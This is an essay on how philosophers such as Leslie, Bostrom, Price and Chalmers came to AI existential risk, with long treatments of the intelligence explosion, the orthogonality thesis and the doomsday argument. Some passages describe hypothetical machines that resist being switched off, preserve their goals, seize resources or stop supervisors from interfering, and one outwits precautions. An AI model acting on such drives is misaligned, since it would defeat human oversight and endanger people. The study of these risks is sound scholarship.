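# How philosophers came to AI risk from their earlier research

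## The shared argument and the five starting points

Since the 1990s, a small number of academic philosophers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Hardly any of them began by studying computers. John Leslie worked on cosmology, Nick Bostrom on probability, Huw Price on the direction of time, David Chalmers on consciousness, and Toby Ord and William MacAskill on what well-off people owe to strangers. Others came to the subject through Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who asked how much the lives of future people should count.

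They disagree about a good deal, including how likely the disaster is and who would suffer it. But a common argument runs through much of what they wrote, and it has four steps:

1. Machines may come to surpass human beings in intelligence.
2. They may do so quickly, because intelligent machines could design better machines.
3. The goals of such machines need not be ours.
4. Many different goals would lead a machine to take things that people depend on.

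If all four steps hold, machines might kill or displace humanity without anyone intending it. The steps give grounds for worry but don't establish how likely this outcome is, so philosophers who estimate its probability base their estimates on something else.

### Machines that surpass us, perhaps quickly

The kind of machine in step 1 is usually called a superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A chess computer doesn't meet the definition because it is good at only one thing. The scientific community can do jobs that no single scientist could, but it doesn't meet the definition either because it is not an intellect, and as Bostrom pointed out, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. Chalmers (2010), in *The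 Singularity*, described a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

Bostrom's definition leaves open what the machine is made of and whether it is conscious. Chalmers also set consciousness aside, by stipulating that intelligence, for this argument, is a matter of behaviour. The many philosophers who doubt that a computer could ever have experiences can therefore still accept step 1, and a machine that can outplan every government on Earth is a problem whether or not it has experiences.

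A more awkward objection is that intelligence is not a single thing that machines could have more of. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, suggested dropping the word and asking instead whether machines might control their environment better than humans, who already do so much better than other species.

Step 2 goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician and former colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile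 enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before this proviso, although AI risk is largely the question of what happens if the proviso fails. Good's paper was hardly a warning, since it opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

The passage makes a stronger case that machines will become more intelligent than that they will do so fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more intelligent again, and the gains keep halving. Improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and nothing in the passage rules out such shrinking gains.

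Chalmers treated growth in speed separately from growth in intelligence. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on the computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point, but Chalmers thought that speed and intelligence might both still go far past the human level in a relatively short time.

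Good expected his machine by 2000. The missed date doesn't undermine the argument, because none of its steps depends on a date. Speed does determine how long people would have to notice and correct a mistake. Someone who rejects step 2 can still accept the other three steps, but would expect the danger to develop more slowly.

### Goals, and what follows from having them

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. It implies that a very intelligent agent need not be wise. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) illustrates the thesis with an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

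Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and his argument depends on that definition. Philosophers who believe that reason can tell us what to want will object that a fully rational being would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answered with an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that when he plans, he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and that skill is what would make a machine powerful.

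The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. A reader can accept that a superintelligent AI whose goal is to count grains of sand could exist and still think that nobody will ever make one. Bostrom also claimed that an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. He asserted this engineering claim more than he argued for it, and a good part of the practical risk depends on it.

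Even a sand-counter might be harmful because of step 4, instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom's own list of these means consists of staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

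A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, which use up matter and energy. Anyone who might switch the machine off is a threat to that goal. Bostrom observed in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

Giving the machine a modest goal would not obviously solve the problem. A machine built to maximise its chance of having made 32 paperclips could keep re-checking the count forever, and gather resources to do so, unless another goal outweighed this one.

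Bostrom thought the case was strongest for a machine that has no serious rivals and whose technology makes new resources easy to obtain. He conceded that competition between several superintelligent agents would raise strategic complications that nobody yet fully understood. Step 4 therefore depends on step 2 more than the numbered list suggests, since a fast explosion is one obvious way for a single machine to end up without rivals. A reason to take resources is also dangerous only if the machine has some means of getting them.

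### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover.

In his AI example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, in the process killing the person who asked. In 2002 he attributed this to a mistake by the programmers, who had made a subgoal into a final goal. By 2012 his argument no longer depended on such a mistake, because the pi machine would have a reason to do much the same even with its goal exactly as specified.

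The word "potential" brings in a judgement about what would be worth having in the future, and here the philosophers already start to disagree. Price and his colleagues in Cambridge used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species from human technology. Suppose that machines replaced humanity entirely and went on to lead long and happy lives. That would be a catastrophe on Price's wording but perhaps not on Bostrom's, because Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived and might have flourished. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, reported that several people working on AI thought such a replacement might be a good thing. He objected that the computers, however smart, might not be conscious, and would then have no lives worth living.

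### Who came from where

Anthropic reasoning, one of the starting points, is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist, as observers, where and when they do. It led to the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in the order of human births makes a short human future more likely than we thought. Uploading, another starting point, means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

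| Starting point | Main figures | Research before or alongside | Work on AI or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reasoning | John Leslie | *Universes* (1989) | *The End of the World* (1996) |
| | Nick Bostrom | *Anthropic Bias* (2002) | Papers of 1998, 2002 and 2012 |
| The value of the future | Derek Parfit's successors, such as Nick Beckstead; Bostrom again | Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) | Bostrom's 2002 paper; Beckstead's thesis on the far future (2013) |
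| Time and cosmology | Huw Price | *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996) | Co-founds a Cambridge research centre (2012); essay of 2013 |
| Consciousness and uploading | David Chalmers | *The Conscious Mind* (1996) | *The Singularity* (2010) |
| Practical ethics | Toby Ord, William MacAskill | Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge income to charity (2009) | Ord's *The Precipice* (2020); MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) |

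Bostrom belongs to two routes. He wrote a book on anthropic reasoning, and his definition of existential risk depends on the value of everything that intelligent life might still become. His paper on superintelligence came out four years before the book, so his work on anthropic reasoning may not have come before his work on AI.

Price's change of subject looks much more abrupt. According to *Huw Price*, a profile page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney from 2002 to 2012. In 2012 he founded the Cambridge centre with the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

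### How to compare the routes

A philosopher's earlier work might supply a premise for the argument about AI. It might also supply a method. Chalmers, for example, wanted to set out a loose and speculative line of thought as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. Other work might supply a value, such as the view that lives thousands of years from now matter as much as lives today, or a question that people in computing had little reason to ask. It might also supply only a contact. Price became involved after he shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen.

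The argument about AI can be made without the earlier work, because none of its four steps mentions birth order, the direction of time or the worth of future generations. Adding those ideas can raise the probability of disaster or the stakes, or change the account of what would be lost. Their effect is unusually easy to check in Leslie's case, because he published his estimate of the danger both before and after he took the doomsday argument into account.

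The routes also led to different views of who or what is harmed, how badly, how probably, and what people should do. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) lists several judgements of the probability. Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent. Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. The legal scholar Richard Posner called the risk "significant" but gave no figure, and Bostrom thought it misguided to go below 25 per cent for an existential disaster within the century. These judgements cover different periods and outcomes, and all of them combine AI with other dangers such as engineered disease. Bostrom also suspected a publication bias, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

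Biography cannot settle these questions. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a theory actually developed (the context of discovery) from its rational reconstruction (the context of justification) (Aufrecht 2010, *Values in Science*). Whether an argument began with a taxi ride or a lifetime of work in ethics, it can be sound or unsound.

A life story also doesn't reliably show where an argument came from. The historian Quentin Skinner argued in *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (1966) that when a thinker names an influence, historians learn something about how he sees himself, but they still have to show that the influence was real. The thinker may have picked up the ideas through intermediaries, or may prefer to name a grander source. Chalmers recalls in a footnote that these ideas interested him as a student, that he first heard them called the "singularity"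 in 1997, and that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference in New York, spurred him to think further. He doesn't mention his research on consciousness there. The claim that this research led him to the subject therefore goes beyond his own testimony, though it may well have shaped his later work on it.

Skinner doubted that any procedure could turn such testimony into evidence about the influence itself. That seems too strict for events this recent, because we can check the recollections against dated papers and acknowledgements. These show, though, that the philosophers read one another a good deal. Bostrom cited Leslie, Chalmers cited Bostrom, and in his 2012 paper Bostrom cited Chalmers and thanked Ord for comments. To prove that a starting point produced an idea, one would have to show that the philosopher could not have found the idea elsewhere, and Good's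 passage had been in print since 1965. A more practical test is whether an argument is incomplete without the piece that came from the earlier research.

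## The doomsday argument and John Leslie's list of dangers

According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. The only extra fact it uses is roughly how many people have lived so far. The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but, according to Leslie, kept fairly quiet about it. Leslie defended it in several papers and then in *The End of the World*, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in *Nature* in 1993, as Bostrom recounts in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996). Whether the argument justifies Leslie's change to his own estimate of the danger, and whether it bears on AI, are separate questions.

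### Two urns and a birth rank

Bostrom is "rather doubtful" that the argument is sound, but he explained it clearly on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, in the episode *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*. In his example, one urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and another holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A coin toss decides which urn you get, and you draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, you multiply the odds by the ratio of those two chances, which is 100,000. You should now be almost certain that you have the small urn.

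Nobody disputes any of that. The doomsday argument puts people in place of balls. The two urns become two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, and the number on the ball becomes your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of all human births. In Bostrom's example there is a 10 per cent chance, going by ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on, that humanity dies out within a century, after about 200 billion people have lived. Otherwise it lasts for millions of years and 200 trillion people live. Your birth rank is about 100 billion. If you were equally likely to have any rank, the chance of having this one would be one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. So:

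- early extinction: 0.10 × 1/(200 billion)
- long future: 0.90 × 1/(200 trillion)

The first product is about 111 times the second, which makes the probability of early extinction about 99 per cent. The exact birth rank doesn't matter, as long as it is below 200 billion. Olum noted in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) that to avoid the conclusion, you would have to start with a probability of early extinction of about one in a thousand or less.

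People dispute the step from balls to people. Bostrom calls the rule behind it the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in some reference class, in this case all humans past, present and future. Bostrom argues that we need some such rule even though no lottery assigned people to centuries. Suppose an experimenter creates 100 people in 100 closed rooms, 90 of them blue on the outside and 10 red. If you wake up in one of the rooms, it seems right to be 90 per cent confident that yours is blue.

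Cosmologists seem to need the rule too. In a big enough universe, local flukes would lead some observers to measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 degrees above absolute zero even if the true average were 2.7. Our measurement of 2.7 counts as evidence about the average only if we assume we probably aren't among the observers misled by flukes.

An obvious objection is that future people don't exist yet, so nobody alive now could have been one of them. Leslie answered with a story about emeralds, which Pereira quotes in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017). An experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 others in a later one. You get an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the earlier century, three people win and 5,000 lose. The sensible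 bet is therefore the later century, even though the 5,000 don't exist yet if you live in the earlier one.

Gott's version uses time instead of births. If we observe something at a random moment of its existence, there is only a 5 per cent chance that the moment falls in the first or last 2.5 per cent. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so with 95 per cent probability it will last for between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. That is far less alarming than Bostrom's 99 per cent. Part of the difference is that Bostrom allowed only two hypotheses, to keep things simple. If populations between 200 billion and 200 trillion were also possible, they would take up some of the probability.

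### Leslie's numbers

In February 1996, Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, a "guesstimate" based on the dangers themselves, and at 40 per cent once he took the doomsday argument into account. His book, published the next month, put the chance that humanity avoids extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves the 30 per cent risk that Bostrom later listed. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted that sentence in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), his review for *Times Higher Education*. He complained that after so much detail about particular risks, Leslie reported only what he felt "inclined to say", although actuaries have standard methods for combining several causes of death.

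Raising the probability of extinction from 5 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds by about 12.7, from 1:19 to 2:3. Leslie's population figures imply a much bigger change. He estimated that about one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so if we die out soon, we will have lived at a fairly ordinary time. If humanity survives for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do. The first figure is 1,000 times the second, and multiplying the odds by 1,000 raises 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Leslie also allowed in his article that the second figure might be less than one in ten million, which would make early extinction nearly certain.

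So Leslie used only a small part of the argument's apparent force. His article doesn't explain why, but he later recommended the argument "in a weakened form" in *Risking human extinction* (1999) because the world is probably indeterministic, meaning that the present doesn't determine everything that will happen. He said again in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008) that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

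The emerald story helps show why this matters. In it, the plan fixes the number of later emeralds from the start. Suppose instead that the experimenter hands out the first three, and a truly random event then decides whether anybody gets the other 5,000. When the first three people receive their emeralds, there is no fact yet about how many there will be, and it is hard to see how those people could be a random draw from a total that doesn't exist. Olum, who rejected the doomsday argument altogether, suspected that a problem of this kind lay behind Leslie's caution. For example, an experimenter who has to fill the first ten rooms before tossing the coin can't also place you at random among a thousand.

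Leslie gave no formula for the size of the discount. A weighted average of the full result, 98 per cent, and the original 5 per cent comes to 40 per cent if the full result has a weight of a little over a third. Leslie may have had roughly that in mind, or the 40 per cent may have been a second guesstimate. Either way, the doomsday argument alone does not produce the figure, which also depends heavily on Leslie's judgement, drawn from another part of philosophy, about how open the future is.

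### Computers on the list

Bracewell's review reproduces the full list of more than twenty risks from Leslie's book, of which AI is one. Seven are familiar, including nuclear war, pollution and disease. Two further groups cover risks that people often overlook. These include nine man-made disasters, among them "Disasters connected with computers", genetic engineering, nanotechnology, a new big bang in a laboratory, and an unwillingness to rear children.

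Leslie's article has only a paragraph or so on the subject, and it mixes several worries. Computers already controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret. They also ran information systems that society increasingly relied on and that might fail catastrophically. Neither danger requires an intelligent machine. A third possibility was "grey goo", in which tiny machines with computers inside them copy themselves uncontrollably, but Leslie thought this was probably two or three centuries away.

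Leslie's remaining worry was that humanity would be replaced deliberately, which some AI researchers favoured. He reported that people in the field often expected computers to overtake humans within the coming century, and that at least one expert had announced he was working towards replacing us. He added that "the computers might soon be working towards it themselves", but didn't say why they would.

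Leslie wrote that machines may surpass us, which is the first step of the four-step argument in the previous section, but he included little of the rest. His article doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, or the idea that a machine with some harmless goal might take the resources people depend on. In his account, the danger comes mainly from people who trust machines with too much or welcome their own replacement because of what he called "bad philosophy".

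None of this depends on the doomsday argument. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who reviewed the book in *Doom soon?* (1997), was sympathetic to its main thrust but found the doomsday argument unconvincing. Readers who reject the argument can take the dangers as seriously as Leslie did and still keep their estimate of the risk at 5 per cent.

### What the argument implies about AI

The doomsday argument raises the probability of every hypothesis on which humanity dies out soon and leaves nobody behind by the same factor. If AI accounted for a fifth of that danger beforehand, it still does afterwards. So the argument gives no reason to fear AI more than engineered disease.

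Things change if the machines that replace us go on to become a vast population, because then it matters whether they belong to the reference class. Take three hypotheses. There is a 5 per cent chance that humans die out soon and have no successors, a 5 per cent chance that machines take over soon and multiply, and a 90 per cent chance of a long human future. As before, a short history contains 200 billion observers and a long one 200 trillion, whether the later ones are humans or machines. The self-sampling assumption then gives these results:

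| Hypothesis | Before | After, if machines count as observers | After, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction, no successors | 5% | 98.1% | 49.6% |
| Machine takeover, vast machine population | 5% | 0.1% | 49.6% |
| Long human future | 90% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

If machines count as observers, a takeover would make us exceptionally early among them, so its probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. If they don't count, a takeover is like any other early end to the human line, and its probability rises to about 50 per cent. The total chance that humans are gone early is 98 or 99 per cent in either case, but the probability that machines succeed us differs by a factor of about 500.

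If only conscious beings are observers, Leslie's doubt about whether computers would be conscious makes a machine takeover both worse and more probable. The doomsday argument counts most heavily against the future hoped for by the people he was criticising, in which machine successors are conscious, happy and very numerous.

The two readings date back to at least August 1998, when Bostrom discussed Leslie's book on an internet mailing list. Another contributor had suggested that we might be only halfway through the history of organic humans, even if most later minds ran on computers. Bostrom (1998) replied, "But what's so relevant about being organic?" Two days later the economist Robin Hanson, having reread Leslie, objected to putting biological and post-biological minds in one reference class. Bostrom had already granted that it was "not clear" whether they belonged together, and suspected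 there might be some loophole if the later minds were fundamentally different from ours.

Raphael Bousso, a physicist at Berkeley, did put them together. When the website Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think, Bousso argued in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future* (2015) that we are probably typical among intelligent beings, human or artificial. He concluded that humans are extremely unlikely to last for many millions of years, and that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of thinking machines is just as unlikely to supplant us. He conceded that our ancestors ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by reasoning this way. But if everyone bets that they aren't among the first 0.1 per cent, 99.9 per cent of them win. Bousso thought we would probably be gone within a million years, but added that we can't infer from typicality whether AI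 will be the cause.

Pereira used the same idea to argue that we will probably never build a superintelligence. Humans are a tiny minority of the conscious creatures on Earth, so if we count individuals, it is already surprising to be human. To avoid this problem, Pereira counted moments of experience and weighted each one by the size of the mind that has it, so that a moment of a human's experience counts for more than a moment of a mouse's. He then argued that if we create one superintelligence, many will follow, and their enormous minds will dominate all the experience there ever is. That would make us very untypical. Since we should expect to be typical, he concluded, we should doubt that we will ever create one.

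Pereira considered two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is that future computers might mostly run simulations of creatures like us, but he thought a simulated world would usually have fewer resources for minds than the world running it. The second is that digital computers might be incapable of consciousness, as the philosopher John Searle argued. Pereira disagreed, and noted that Searle regarded the brain as a kind of machine, so a conscious artificial machine might be possible too.

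Pereira's weighting looks rather convenient. He needs human minds to outweigh those of all mice, birds and fish combined, and he admits that nobody knows whether they do. If they don't, we are already untypical and his argument fails. Without the weighting, though, the argument wouldn't cover the case Bostrom thought most dangerous, a single machine with no rivals. One such machine adds only one observer to the total, so a headcount gives no reason to think it improbable. Even if the argument succeeds, it isn't much comfort, because, as Pereira said, the reason we never build a superintelligence might be that we destroy ourselves first.

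### Objections to the argument itself

Mark Greenberg, a philosopher who reviewed Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, thought the argument first went wrong in its urn analogy. Drawing a low number favours the small urn only if the draw is random and that ball was certain to be in the small urn. Suppose one urn holds balls 1 to 100, the other holds ten chosen at random from the same numbers, and you draw ball 3. The small urn had a one in ten chance of containing ball 3, and if it did, you had a one in ten chance of drawing it, so the overall chance is one in a hundred. The chance of drawing ball 3 from the large urn is also one in a hundred, so the draw is not evidence for either urn.

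Greenberg argued that people can't meet both conditions. If you could have had any birth rank, you might well never have existed if human history were short. If you were bound to be among the early humans whatever happened later, your early birth is equally likely whether human history is short or long. Leslie replied, in a public exchange, that only the actual course of history matters, that you certainly exist in it, and that a huge future population would still make you exceptionally early. Greenberg answered that if you could not have been born later, calling your early birth unlikely assumes that the future population will be small.

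Bostrom's coloured-rooms thought experiment doesn't help Leslie here, because it contains 100 people whatever happens. The doomsday argument compares histories with different numbers of people, so it also requires an assumption about whether your existence is itself evidence for the larger number.

The self-indication assumption says that your existence is evidence that more people exist. Olum defended it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom, as Olum describes them, would start at 50 per cent for heads and rise to 99 per cent after seeing the room number. Olum would start at 99 per cent for tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads.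 The room number then brings him back to 50 per cent. In Bostrom's example, your existence divides the odds of early extinction by 1,000 and your birth rank multiplies them by 1,000, so the probability stays at 10 per cent. The same cancellation undoes the results in the table above and Pereira's conclusion.

Olum also thought that the doomsday argument led to absurdities. Suppose we learn that a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage but not kill everyone. We firmly plan to colonise space if the star explodes and to stay at home if it doesn't. An explosion would then lead to an enormous future population and make us exceptionally early among all humans, so by the doomsday reasoning the star probably won't explode. The same reasoning applies even if the star has already exploded or failed to explode. Bostrom, who found similar cases himself,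 argued that they are less bad than they look.

The self-indication assumption has its own awkward results. It implies that if two theories of the universe fit the data equally well and one contains a trillion times as many observers, we should be almost certain of that one without doing any experiment. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. The assumption can also support pessimism about our future. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used it to argue that much of whatever stops civilisations from spreading through space probably lies ahead of us.

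Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, tried to avoid both assumptions. If you know that a coin is fair, you should normally be 50 per cent confident that it will land heads. Thomas held that this rule is meant for people in ordinary circumstances, who know who they are and roughly when they live. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of ending after 100 billion people and a 50 per cent chance of ending after 100 quadrillion, and you are the 70 billionth, the self-sampling assumption multiplies the odds of early doom by a million. Thomas answered that 50 per cent is already how confident you should be once you know your birth rank, so you have no reason to revise it. This implies that someone who had forgotten everything about who they were and when they lived should be extremely confident in the larger population. But nobody is ever in that position, and Thomas didn't mind if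 the theory has surprising implications there. Dieks (2007), who had first raised the self-indication reply years earlier, reached a similar view without relying on that assumption.

This seems the right place to locate the disagreement for any reader who has to choose what to do with Leslie's 5 per cent.

Leslie already knew roughly where he stood in human history when he arrived at that figure. If it was his considered estimate of the chance, then under Thomas's rule he should keep it. His birth rank should change it only if it was a provisional figure, formed as though he had no idea when he lived. Greenberg had made the related point that anyone who estimates the risk of extinction from now on already assumes that humanity has survived this long. However, Thomas's rule applies most directly to known chances, like those of a coin, and a rough estimate about five centuries of technology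 is much less reliable.

The argument still has defenders. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) starts from everything a person knows about herself, including her birth rank. Somebody exactly like her could exist only at that rank, so a longer history gives her no extra chances to exist. The self-indication assumption's boost to large populations therefore doesn't arise, and the penalty on them remains. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman describe this penalty as fairly mild and say strong evidence of other kinds can easily outweigh it.

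Brewer and colleagues also think the problem of choosing a reference class is only apparent. Olum had illustrated the problem with a case in which tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. On Leslie's and Bostrom's approach, a human in one of the first ten rooms has to decide whether she could have been a chimpanzee before she can say how the coin landed. Brewer and colleagues answer that different classes address different questions, and that any class will do if it is large enough for the question at hand. The table above partly supports them, since humans probably end early in both columns. When the question is whether machines will outnumber us, their rule requires a class that includes the machines, which leads to the 0.1 per cent. They don't require the machines to be conscious, whereas Pereira does, so the conclusion still depends a good deal on what one takes oneself to be a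 typical example of.

In a related dispute, some researchers, Bostrom among them, have argued that the historical record makes catastrophes look too rare, because nobody would be left to observe one that had killed everyone. They call these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". Suppose each generation faces a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. Any survivors would typically find eruptions in only about one generation in 11, and would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

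Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this leaves out half the evidence. Our long survival is also a strong sign that eruptions are rare, which cancels the selection effect. A Martian who had watched the Earth throughout, and whose existence never depended on what happened here, would estimate the rate of eruptions directly from the observed frequency, and we have essentially the same evidence as the Martian. If Thomas is right, the geological record is a fair guide to the risk from the volcanoes and asteroids on Leslie's list. There is no comparable record for machines that surpass us, so estimates of that danger have to come from arguments about how such machines would behave.

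## Nick Bostrom's path from anthropic reasoning to superintelligence

Bostrom was already spending much of his time on the doomsday argument in 1997, as a doctoral student in London. He discussed both that argument and AI in the essay *Predictions from Philosophy* (1997, revised 1998), which is the best early evidence of how his work on probability was connected to his interest in AI.

### A philosophy that makes predictions

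In the essay, Bostrom proposed a new job for philosophers. He thought technology was moving so fast that humanity would soon face questions too broad for any one science, and that people who understood several sciences and were trained in careful argument ought to work on them. He also claimed that some old philosophical puzzles bear on what will happen. For example, if people come to believe that computers can't be conscious, they will be less willing to let machines replace humanity. What people believe about whether a person would survive uploading will also affect what happens.

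Bostrom discussed the doomsday argument first, then the search for alien life, superintelligence, uploading and cosmology. He had once thought the doomsday argument was flawed and that he could explain why, but he was no longer so certain. In a footnote, he observed that the argument yields a separate prediction for each class of beings descended from us. He suggested that we might want to include superhuman computers in the class if we wouldn't regard being replaced by something arguably superior as a doomsday "in any interesting sense". Leslie had counted such replacement among the dangers.

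Bostrom put the chance that somebody would create superintelligence within 40 years, by the late 2030s, at more than 50 per cent. He pointed to the growth of computing power and to several attempts to model the brain, including a Japanese project to build one with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. None of the forecast came from anthropic reasoning. He thought that extrapolating the growth in processor speed beyond 15 years was very uncertain, so the trend covered less than half of the forecast period. His estimate looks more like a judgement about the whole field than the result of a calculation.

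He then listed questions that a "philosophy of superintelligence" should address. Could we program such a mind to be good? Could it outwit people who had taken strict precautions against it? Could we use one superintelligence to control another? These questions became central to his book on superintelligence 17 years later. In 1997, however, he didn't yet present AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The extinction risks he described in any detail came from nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom.

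### A machine that can rewire itself

The essay also contains a short argument about motivation. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence he calls "autopotent", meaning that it thoroughly understands its own workings and can rewire itself in any way it likes. Its makers want it to solve a hard physics problem, so they arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds.

If pleasure is the system's ultimate goal, solving the physics problem is only a means to it, and a poor one. The system can turn the pleasure on directly, make it as intense as possible and keep it going indefinitely, so it will do that and ignore the problem.

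Now suppose that the system's ultimate goal is to solve the physics problem. It could still rewire itself to feel pleasure, or to believe falsely that it had found the answer. But it judges these options by its current goal, and neither solves the problem, so it keeps working on the physics. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be a selfish pleasure-seeker. Pleasure might still partly motivate such an agent if it also valued leaving its own motives unchanged.

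In 1997, Bostrom treated the pleasure-seeking machine as one that wouldn't work. He assumed it would expect its supervisors not to interfere. If it did expect interference, it would have a reason to stop them, so it might be dangerous as well as useless.

An external goal can also be dangerous. The machine in Bostrom's 2002 example, which uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, has the kind of goal he recommended in 1997. It is so dangerous partly because it doesn't get distracted by pleasure or fool itself about the answer.

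Two of his later ideas already appear here. The rule that the system should not tamper with its own motives resembles goal preservation, which he listed in 2012 as a means useful for almost any end. He also doubted the popular idea that superintelligent minds would take up intellectual or spiritual pursuits without being built to value them, and he warned against assuming that human psychology carries over to machines. He later made a similar point in general form as the orthogonality thesis.

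### The silent sky

Bostrom's section on alien life starts from a puzzle associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. By the estimate Bostrom used, the visible universe contains about 10²⁰ habitable planets, yet we see no sign that any civilisation has spread from one of them. Robin Hanson, the economist who later debated the doomsday argument with Bostrom online, concluded that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that colonises space must be extremely improbable. He called this barrier the Great Filter.

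Our prospects depend heavily on where the filter lies. If the steps up to our own stage have a combined chance of one in 10²⁰, we are a rare accident and may already have passed the filter. But if the combined chance is one in 10¹⁰, about ten billion planets have produced civilisations like ours, and none has spread visibly. Our own chance of doing so would then be very small.

This is why Bostrom hoped that Mars was sterile. If life began independently on two planets in one solar system, it must be common, and the filter must lie at some later step. Bostrom thought it probably didn't lie between the apes and us, because that step took only about two million years. But a slow step isn't necessarily an improbable one. Bostrom noted in 2002 that oxygen breathing couldn't evolve until enough oxygen had built up in the air, which took hundreds of millions of years, and that it was more or less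 bound to evolve after that.

A filter that lies ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation. In his New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes Bostrom's argument that asteroids and volcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would survive them by luck. A better candidate is a technology that nearly all advanced civilisations discover and that nearly always destroys them.

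Bostrom gave AI a different role in *Predictions from Philosophy*, although it may seem to fit that description perfectly. He argued that a civilisation can have more of whatever it values if it colonises space, and that expansion also makes it safer. Explaining the silence by choice therefore requires a reason why every civilisation would decide to stay at home. He suggested that superintelligent machines might all discover the same sound reason not to expand, and then persuade or force their societies to comply.

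That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis. If machines can have almost any goal, a reason that motivates one of them need not motivate another. Bostrom's argument for expansion held up much better. It closely resembles instrumental convergence, with civilisations in place of machines, so his work on why we see no signs of extraterrestrial life had prepared him for the idea he later credited to Omohundro.

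### Why AI explains the silence poorly

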